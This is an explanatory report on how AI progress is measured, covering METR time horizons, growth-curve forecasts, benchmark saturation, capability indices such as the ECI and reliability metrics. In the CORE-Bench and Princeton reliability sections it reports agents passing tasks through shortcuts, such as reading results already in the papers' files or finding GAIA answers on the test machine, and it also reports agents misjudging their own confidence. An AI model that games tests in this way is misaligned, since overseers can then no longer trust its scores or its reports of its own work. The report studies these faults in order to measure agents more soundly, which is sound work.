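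Comparing pairs of models gives a rough idea of how much the noise correction matters. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, horizons doubled every 5.8 months. Replacing the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 with Barry's noise-corrected 7 hours 38 minutes gives 6.1 months. Starting instead from o3, released in April 2025 with a horizon of 121 minutes, the doubling time is 3.8 months without the correction and about 5 months with it. (Barry found that noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so o3's figure stays the same.) The correction barely changes the exponential trend since 2019, but it may remove a good part of the recent acceleration.

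The way METR assigned testers to tasks may also bias the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, the recorded times for long tasks are too short and the true slope is steeper than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the rest of the data.

The slope also depends on what counts as success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR holds agents to a fixed success rate at every task length, while people fail more often as tasks get longer. The paper defines a horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The faster figure depends on the human failure rate, and Kwa notes that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

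### The choice of tasks, and training on them

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin quotes the original paper's list of differences: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, resources are seldom scarce, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. The paper also rated tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they shared the awkward features of real work. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the paper's main result.

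The models in that comparison were early, and the best had a horizon of only about an hour. The original paper also found similar, though noisier, trends in various subsets of its tasks. Messiness is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the horizon figures than the slope of the trend. Kwa accepts that the suite probably overstates agents' real performance, because developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade. To avoid this, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the AI companies' own, which Kwa calls hard.

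Training on such tasks could affect the slope as well. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. METR had published descriptions of them, and many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning exercises. A company could buy training data on those topics, and passing one or two more of the tasks would noticeably raise its model's horizon. The post doesn't claim that any company did this deliberately. OpenAI openly aims to make its coding models better at this kind of work, which would have the same effect. If companies have concentrated more on such tasks each year, horizons have grown faster than general ability.

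Leaked test tasks are a separate concern. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. Barry's comparison comes closest to addressing this concern, since most models scored about the same without the published tasks. But it covers fewer tasks than Witkin is worried about, because METR counts only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in version 1.1 as public.

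*How to game the METR plot* also suggests that the exponential trend may come almost automatically from the method. Using only each model's overall accuracy and one assumed steepness for all the success curves, the post still recovers a straight line on the logarithmic chart. A METR employee replied, in a personal capacity, that many other curves give the same trend. Another commenter noted that solving an extra task keeps a model on the line only if the model is released at the right time. The trend is therefore not an artefact of the formula. But the post is right that a horizon contains little information beyond overall accuracy; it mostly converts accuracy into a unit that people understand.

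In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis question whether the unit means anything. They praise the care that went into the tasks but call the vertical axis arbitrary. For example, the time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends mainly on its length, and they find it hard to believe that a model's success rate follows human time across very different tasks. They suggest that one reasonable set of tasks could put GPT-4's horizon at 30 seconds and another at 20 minutes.

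This is a good guess for GPT-4 in particular, because its horizon of about four minutes is in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a weak predictor of difficulty. They found that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite.

Marcus and Davis have a stronger case outside the suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but Kwa puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it. Price should roughly follow working time, and Kwa doesn't know why it failed to predict success.

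### Other growth paths

Even perfect measurements up to today would leave open what comes next. Moss fitted four growth paths to the version 1.1 data and found that they described it about equally well. They agree on the past but give very different dates for future horizons. These are the average forecasts for 50% horizons of one month and of 125 years, a length some forecasters associate with fully automated programming:

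| Growth path | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (the doubling time keeps shrinking) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

A METR researcher replied that an exponential or something slightly faster would probably fit the data since 2019 best. Moss refitted all four paths with the older models included, and they still fitted about equally well. On the exponential path, the doubling time was 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate, so the dispute is only about the future.

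Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth was slowing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth was fastest in June 2025. Their fit minimised errors in the horizons themselves rather than in their logarithms, so the few longest horizons largely determined the curve's shape.

Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the point of fastest growth. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of about two hours, which implies a ceiling of roughly four. Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the low end of the interval for its horizon is above that ceiling. Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate curve, in which basic ability and trained reasoning each follow an S-curve and are multiplied together. It stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then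 falls below it. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra is far above the seven-month trend and above both curves.

These misses count against the particular curves more than the general argument. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a firm forecast. In their account, exponential growth continues only as long as new breakthroughs replace those that no longer produce gains, and a trend line cannot show whether another breakthrough is coming.

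### How extrapolation has fared

People who forecast a departure from the long-run trend have predicted both too much and too little progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not dramatically, faster than before.

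In 2026 the errors were in the opposite direction. On 14 January, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The leading model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by year's end. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

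Seven weeks later, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, did not take that number literally, but she found the individual results hard to dismiss. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months still to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half their attempts at 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by then, if anyone could still measure it.

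Cotra also doubted whether horizons of several weeks would mean much. One person has to keep all of a one-hour debugging job in mind, but a team can divide a month-long project into pieces. If most long projects are made up of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. She expected this to work only partly, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly could take two months.

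METR's November figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and is less than half of her March guess. The comparison is loose because the task suite changed in between. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, reaching 100 hours would take nearly five more months. The original paper's long-run forecast of a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031 now looks late. Starting from 40 hours, agents would reach that horizon in early 2028 at the old seven-month doubling time and in mid-2027 at the current one.

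## Benchmark ceilings and the indices that join many tests

METR revised its task suite in January 2026, and by May the best agents were already near the limit of what it could measure. Benchmarks scored in percent have a ceiling too. Scores near 100% rise slowly however fast the models improve, which is easy to mistake on a chart for a slowdown in AI.

### Why scores follow an S-curve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe benchmark scores with the same S-shaped function that METR uses for its success curves:

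score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's ability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises with ability. It is large when the questions are about equally hard, since a small improvement then turns most of the failures into passes.

In a hypothetical example, one benchmark has slope α = 2 and difficulty *D* = 1, and a harder one has the same slope but *D* = 3. The best model's ability starts at 0 and rises by 0.55 every year.

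| Year | Ability | Score, *D* = 1 | Score, *D* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 55% | 2% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 79% | 6% |
| 4 | 2.20 | 92% | 17% |
| 5 | 2.75 | 97% | 38% |

Ability rises by the same amount every year, but the yearly gain on the easier benchmark grows from 17 percentage points to 26 and then drops to 5, because by then the model fails few of the questions. On the harder benchmark, the same models seem to be speeding up over the same years, so the late flattening is a property of the easier test.

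No one could know this from the easier test's scores alone. If a benchmark's questions ranged evenly from easy to hard, its score would rise in proportion to ability. Had that benchmark produced the sequence 12%, 29%, 55%, 79%, 92%, 97%, growth in ability really would have slowed, and the gain in year five would have been only about one-fifth of the gain in year two. Fitting the formula to one benchmark can't distinguish these two cases, because the formula assumes the S-shape. Distinguishing them requires results from other tests.

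Chance makes the top of the curve even harder to interpret. On a test of 100 questions, the rise from 29% to 55% is nearly four times the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap from luck alone. The rise from 92% to 97% reflects an identical gain in ability but is only 1.7 times its standard error, too small to pass the usual test of significance.

Scores on real benchmarks also rarely range from 0 to 100%. Guessing keeps multiple-choice scores above 0, and Ho and colleagues note that mistakes in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and the curve levels off there.

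### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer separate the top models statistically and those models are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but far from that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again. The paper rejects the common practice of calling a benchmark saturated once models match humans on it, because models can all beat humans and still differ clearly from one another.

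To put a number on this, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by the standard error of that gap. Calling the result *R*, they define the saturation index as

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

The index is near 1 when the top five scores lie within the noise and near 0 when they are far apart.

The standard error depends on the number of questions, *n*, which ranges from a handful to hundreds of thousands across Akhtar and colleagues' benchmarks. With the full count, the largest benchmarks would hardly ever register as saturated, so they calculate the standard error as if each benchmark had only √*n* questions.

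Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 1,000-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 90%. The index is 0.93 (very high) when calculated with √*n* and 0.09 (low) when calculated with all 1,000 questions. Making this switch across the whole sample left the ranking of benchmarks much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. Most moved to a neighbouring band. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is thus fairly robust, while the number counted as saturated depends a good deal on the method.

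The index also doesn't guarantee that the second condition is met. Nobody knows a benchmark's true ceiling, so Akhtar and colleagues substitute the best score so far. As a result, five models clustered around 20% also get a high index value. The researchers warn against reading such a cluster as a solved task.

The study's sample of 60 text-only benchmarks draws on 61 model cards and technical reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, and on widely cited benchmarks from the research literature. The benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old, and 29 of them were saturated.

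A benchmark's age strongly predicted saturation, as one would expect if models keep improving. Expert-curated benchmarks took longer to saturate. Using multiple-choice rather than open-ended answers made little difference, and neither did keeping the test questions private. This last result is surprising, since developers keep questions private to stop models from learning the answers. It would make sense if models saturate benchmarks mostly by becoming more capable, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to tell.

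The advantage of expert curation is also uncertain because the comparison mixes benchmarks of different ages. Expert-made benchmarks may look durable partly because they are newer. Benchmark size also predicted saturation, but the formula for the index includes size, so some of that relationship is built in.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a saturated benchmark was a valid measure, models can now do the task, so saturation isn't always a defect.

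### CORE-Bench after its scores reached the ceiling

Developers usually respond to saturation by switching to a harder test, as when MMLU-Pro followed MMLU. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead re-examines a saturated benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, to see what its high scores consisted of. In each of the benchmark's 45 tasks, an agent receives the code, data and README file of a published paper in computer science, medicine or the social sciences, and has to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini had already brought an agent close to a perfect score, after correcting a few grading errors by hand.

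Nadgir and colleagues used language models to flag suspicious passages in the agents' logs, then checked the flagged runs and every failed task themselves. They found errors in 15 tasks. Some had wrong reference answers or badly formed questions, and others were impossible to solve. They also found shortcuts in 20 tasks. For example, some of the papers' files already contained the results, so an agent could read off the answer without running any code.

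The errors in the answer key lowered scores by marking good work as failure, while the shortcuts raised them by letting agents pass without doing the task. Both faults had been hard to notice earlier because weaker agents seldom got far enough to run into them. A benchmark's scores may therefore be least trustworthy in the years when they are rising fastest, before anyone has had reason to examine the test closely.

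The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks after repairs, removals and ten additions. Agents did just as well on it, so shortcuts had not produced the ceiling. The best got all 39 tasks right, and several others missed one, for a score of 97.4% (95% interval 86.8% to 99.5%).

The results depended heavily on the scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI, the company's own coding tool, and 51.3% with the same reasoning setting in CORE-Agent, a scaffold from academic researchers. Yet the only perfect score came from Claude Opus 4.6 running in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 scored 82.1% in OpenCode, another scaffold.

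The scaffolds also failed in different ways. In 14 of the 26 failures with CORE-Agent, the agent calculated the wrong quantity. In most of the 20 failures with OpenCode, the agent ran out of time while trying one fix after another, couldn't install the software it needed, or gave up.

Nadgir and colleagues next tested whether the high scores carried over to other fields. They wrote tasks from physics, engineering and economics, with a couple from computer science, and ran 12 agents on the final 19. The top five agents again scored close to 100%, with no significant differences between them. These scores may be slightly too high, because the last round of checks covered only the failed tasks. Nadgir and colleagues dropped five of those as faulty, but would have kept any faulty task that agents happened to pass.

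Agents that the benchmark could no longer rank by accuracy still differed in efficiency, in how consistently they got the same outcome on repeated runs, and in how well the model and scaffold worked together. They all judged their own work poorly. Five Codex CLI agents, asked after each run how confident they were, gave an average of 32%, although 93% of the runs had succeeded. The agents reported less confidence when they had met more error messages, but the number of error messages had no relation to success. None of them did better than random guessing at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, so they could not help a user decide which answers to check.

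The last part of the study was a small randomized experiment in which people tried to reproduce 20 papers in machine learning and social science, either alone or with an agent. Those with an agent took about half as long. The true gain is probably larger, because a fifth of the people working alone hit the three-hour limit before finishing, while everyone with an agent finished. Another decimal place of accuracy on CORE-Bench would not measure this practical benefit.

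### Linking tests through the models that took them

A capability index deals with saturation by moving to new benchmarks while keeping scores on the same scale. This is possible as long as some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, because their scores show how much harder the new one is.

Suppose a model scores 88% on benchmark X and 12% on benchmark Y, and both have a slope of 2. By the formula, its ability is one unit above X's difficulty and one unit below Y's, so Y is two units harder than X. Suppose a newer model takes only Y and scores 50%. Its ability equals Y's difficulty, which is one unit above the first model's ability. Its predicted score on X is 98%, though nobody has tested it there.

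Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. The fit used no release dates or training budgets. When they plotted the abilities against time, the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), the rate in the table above.

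The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference *C* − *D* the same, so the predictions don't change. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with continuously updated data, but fixes its scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

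Epoch AI now fits the index with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) cites better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the two anchor models define the scale and so have no uncertainty, while every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

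The ECI has no formal maximum, but it can't assign a meaningful value to a model that gets nearly everything right on every available test. The index therefore depends on a steady supply of hard benchmarks, and the difficulty of the newest ones is the least well estimated. Ho and colleagues expect that they overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks, because most models had scored close to zero on them, where the curve is flat and scores provide little information.

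The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and know that it is not strictly true. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bug reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall ability predicts. On GeoBench, which uses images, Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula still accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

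Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field. Conversely, the index will overrate models whose developers train them toward popular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more than others, in which case those models are further behind the leaders than their ECI scores indicate. Statistical linking can't correct a faulty answer key either, so the errors in a benchmark like CORE-Bench Hard would carry over into any index that used it.

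### What an index point means

A one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage-point gain on every benchmark. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult in that a model with an ECI of about 145 should score 50% on either. ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so near that level the same ECI gain should raise a model's score more on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

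| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

When a model gains the same ten points on the index, its WeirdML score rises by half and its ARC-AGI score nearly triples. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gain 14 index points a year, that rise takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

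Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This follows from the formula, in which a ten-point rise always multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 2 on WeirdML and 8 on ARC-AGI. Treating equal multiples of the odds as equal gains in ability is a choice of definition, and a different definition would fit the data just as well.

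To see this, replace each ability by *A* = e^*C* and each difficulty by *B* = e^*D*. The formula becomes

score = 1/(1 + (*B*/*A*)^α)

and every predicted score is exactly the same as before. But where *C* rose by 0.55 units a year, *A* grows by 73% a year. Progress is linear on the first scale and exponential on the second, and no benchmark result could show that either scale is the right one.

Replacing *A* with the agent's horizon and *B* with the time the task takes a human turns the rewritten formula into METR's success curve, so an index score behaves much like the logarithm of a horizon.

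However, a change of scale cannot remove a sudden change of pace. If progress jumps from 6 units a year to 14 on some date, it jumps by the same factor on that date on any smooth scale. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that three of four capability measures, including the ECI and METR's horizon, had sped up when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. One cannot tell from such a speed-up whether AI had begun to contribute to its own development.

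Unlike METR's time horizon, an index needs no human timings, because difficulty is inferred from which models fail. METR now publishes an index too, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues included in the November 2026 update that introduced the longer tasks, with an appendix on its modelling method. MCI and ECI scores are on different scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Converting between them would require a set of models with scores on both.

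### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported an ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest so far, and 169 for GPT-6 Astra. On this index, Fable 5.2 is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI fitted a trend of 14 points a year to reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without such reasoning. The reasoning trend used data from 1 September. Extending its line to 12 November gives 168, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range. The trend should produce a result this high about one time in twenty, so the score is only weak evidence of faster progress. Epoch AI has also changed its fitting method since September, and that alone can move scores.

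Small gaps between models mean even less. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 and three other models were within 1.5 points of it, but the 90% interval for each of the four was about six points wide.

### Converting points to hours

Because index points are so abstract, people like to translate them into time horizons. Ho and colleagues took the models that also had METR results, fitted a line to about 60% of them, and tested it on the rest. They obtained

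horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

which accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. That is better than most single benchmarks managed. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were worse than useless for predicting horizons, which is odd given that METR's tasks are mostly software tasks too.

With ability rising by 0.55 units a year, this formula implies that horizons double about every 4.1 months. The ends of the interval for the rate of progress, 0.45 and 0.67, give doubling times of 5.0 and 3.4 months. The paper gives around 5 months in its text and about 4 in a footnote. Ho and colleagues extended the trend by three years, to October 2028, and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

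Epoch AI's simpler rule of thumb, that the time horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, roughly matched one recent result. GPT-6 Astra is 19 points above GPT-5, or 3.8 doublings. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on METR's original suite and 214 minutes on version 1.1, so the rule predicts 32 or 50 hours for GPT-6 Astra. METR measured about a work week on its new suite.

The rule is still fragile, because an error in points multiplies the estimate in hours. For Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 24 points above GPT-5, the rule gives about 100 hours from the version 1.1 figure. The estimate would be 228 hours if a doubling takes 4 points, and 57 hours if it takes 6. An error of three points in the index score, which is about what the published intervals allow, would change the estimate by a further factor of 1.5.

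Each doubling of the time horizon may also now require a larger gain in ability than before. Models needed little extra ability to cross the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Any conversion calibrated partly on models from that stretch would use too few points per doubling and overstate the horizons of later models. GPT-6 Astra's result shows no sign of this yet, but a single comparison across two task suites is weak evidence.

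The largest errors come from treating a converted horizon as a forecast of work in a company. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted ECI scores into 80% horizons and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had reported for AI on their own research work. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. When Naam used the best ECI scores as of 1 September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

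These ratios, which Naam takes as proof that the charts are wrong, combine at least two gaps: the error in converting index points to METR horizons, and the difference between METR's tidy tasks and a company's ordinary work. The check on GPT-6 Astra suggests that the conversion is off by much less than a factor of 33, at least for 50% horizons. If so, most of Naam's gap comes from the difference in the work and would remain even if METR had measured every horizon directly.

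## Repeated runs and the inference to reliability

An agent fails about half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. People who hand over work without checking it usually need a much higher success rate, sometimes 98% or more. A rising 50% horizon is therefore weak evidence of dependable work unless one also knows how long a task can be before the agent's success rate drops below 98% or 99%, and the 50% horizon does not determine that length.

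### Two curves through the same 50% point

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. METR's logistic curve is one way to get from that point to other success rates. A simpler curve assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is the same throughout the task. The chance of success then halves with every 10 hours of human time:

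*p* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Solving for *t* gives a *p*-horizon of *h* × log(1/*p*)/log 2. The 99% horizon is then *h*/69, or about 9 minutes. On the logistic curve with β = 0.6, it is about *h*/2,100, or 17 seconds.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard rate | Logistic curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1 hour |
| 95% | 44 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| 98% | 17 minutes | 55 seconds |
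| 99% | 9 minutes | 17 seconds |

Given a thousand one-minute jobs, this agent would fail about one under the first curve and about 21 under the second.

The steepness of the logistic curve matters as much as the choice of curve. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the 99% horizon should be about a hundredth of the 50% horizon. That corresponds to β = 1 and would give the ten-hour agent a 99% horizon of 6 minutes.

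Theory doesn't settle which curve to use, because researchers disagree about why failure varies with task length. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents doing long tasks, lists whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks as an open problem.

### Measuring a 99% horizon directly

An alternative is to give an agent many short tasks and count its failures. Kwa, writing for METR, estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent that fails 1% of tasks has only a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score would be good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. By the same standard, a perfect score on 20 tasks would only show that the failure rate is below about 14%. METR's version 1.1 suite has fewer than 300 tasks across all bands.

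Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for adding different ones. Six runs on each of 50 tasks make 300 runs, but they won't reveal a weakness that none of the 50 tasks exposes. This is why Kwa wants the tasks to be diverse and realistic as well as numerous.

The tasks also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them are broken or are graded against wrong answers, a perfect agent scores 98%, and the 99% horizon of every model comes out as zero. Kwa therefore asks for an error rate far below 1%. Few suites meet that standard. In CORE-Bench Hard, for example, a third of the tasks had errors.

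Even the published 80% horizons are not fully separate measurements, because the logistic curve has only two parameters and results on long tasks affect the fitted curve on short ones. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and β = 0.8, which gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 45 minutes. Its successor does equally well on short tasks but solves more of the very long ones, and the fit gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β = 0.6. The 80% horizon falls to about 1 hour 10 minutes, even though the successor does no worse on tasks of any length. Kwa calls the 80% horizon something of an afterthought and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with a large enough task suite.

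### Similar growth at 50% and 80%

Some people want a 99% horizon. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. In the original paper, the two doubling times differed by only three days. METR's expectation is correct if success curves keep their shape and simply move toward longer tasks, because every horizon then grows by the same factor.

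But a modest change in shape has a large effect at 99%. On a logistic curve, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon and 99^(1/β) times the 99% horizon. Since 99 is about 4^3.3, the second ratio is the first raised to the power 3.3. In this hypothetical pair of models, the first ratio doubles from 5 to 10:

| | Earlier model | Later model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10-fold |
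| 80% horizon | 12 minutes | 1 hour | 5-fold |
| 99% horizon | 17 seconds | 17 seconds | none |

A chart of the first two rows would show the 80% horizon growing a little more slowly than the 50% horizon, but it would not show that the 99% horizon had stayed the same.

It is unclear whether real models have changed in this way. The original paper's ratios were four to six, while METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 has a ratio above ten. When Barry counted every task under 15 minutes as passed, the ratio fell to about 4.5. The formula gives a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds for METR's fit and about 4 minutes for Barry's altered results. So the answer depends heavily on the failures on short tasks, and on whether the agent or a faulty task caused them. METR's reply is good evidence about 80% reliability, but extending it to 99% assumes that the curve keeps its shape.

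Even if the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, it stays a fixed number of doublings behind. For the agent above, the 99% horizon would have to double six more times to reach 10 hours under a constant hazard rate, and eleven more times under the logistic curve. At the latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, agents that complete ten-hour tasks 99% of the time would arrive 22 or 40 months after agents that complete them half the time. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the delay would be three and a half or six and a half years.

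### Always solved, sometimes solved, never solved

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent has an even chance of solving each task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the other half. METR's results for GPT-5 are in between. On tasks near its 50% horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

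This makes a big difference to anyone who needs the same job done repeatedly. Treat the mixed third as coin tosses, pick one of these tasks at random, and run the agent on it eight times:

| | All eight runs succeed | At least one run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every run on every task is a coin toss | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5's pattern of thirds | 33% | 67% |

Researchers write the first kind of score as pass^*k* and the second as pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of runs. The average success rate is 50% in both rows, so it can't distinguish them.

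The 33% may be too high. If METR ran each task six times, as it does now, an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task would still have a 53% chance of solving it all six times. So with more runs, the agent would probably fail at least once on some of the tasks in the "always solved" third.

GPT-5's pattern is much better than an even chance of success on every task if the user can tell in advance which tasks the agent always solves. That user can hand over those tasks, a third of the work, and do the rest some other way. For a user who can't tell, each new task has an even chance of failing, and for a third of tasks further attempts won't help. Retrying the others helps only if the user can recognise a correct result, which for some jobs takes nearly as long as doing the work.

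Trial runs can help predict whether an agent will succeed at a recurring job, though not at a one-off job. Suppose an agent always solves a third of tasks, solves another third half the time, and never solves the rest. If it succeeds in three trial runs of a task, there is an eight-in-nine chance that the task is one it always solves, and the next run has a 94% chance of success. If the agent instead had a 50% chance on every run of every task, the next run's chance would still be 50%. The prediction also assumes that future versions of the task are similar enough to the trial version for the agent to handle them the same way.

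### Reliability and accuracy since 2024

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper* that the AI industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability, or even a good definition of it. With three colleagues at Princeton, they proposed twelve measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which require browsing the web or handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. Every agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The team also tested the agents with five rewordings of the instructions, with tools that failed a fifth of the time, and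 with renamed or reformatted data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness to these changes, and predictability, which is how well the agent's confidence matches its results. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare but severe mistake.

Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily but the reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Princeton later added more models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that on GAIA these two were no more reliable than their predecessors, although all the new models were noticeably more accurate. Across the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

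Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but five failures also score 1. The tracker's least accurate agent, which gets 17% of tasks right, therefore has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate one. The formula is a reasonable way to make the measure independent of accuracy, as the team wanted, but it leaves weak agents little room to improve because their scores are already high. A pass^5 score, which gives credit only for five successes in five runs, would probably have risen much more over the same period.

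A statistical error in the preprint's formula gave every task with mixed results a consistency of 0, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. The team also found that agents could access GAIA's answers, either in a file on the test machine or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The main conclusion still held after they fixed both problems.

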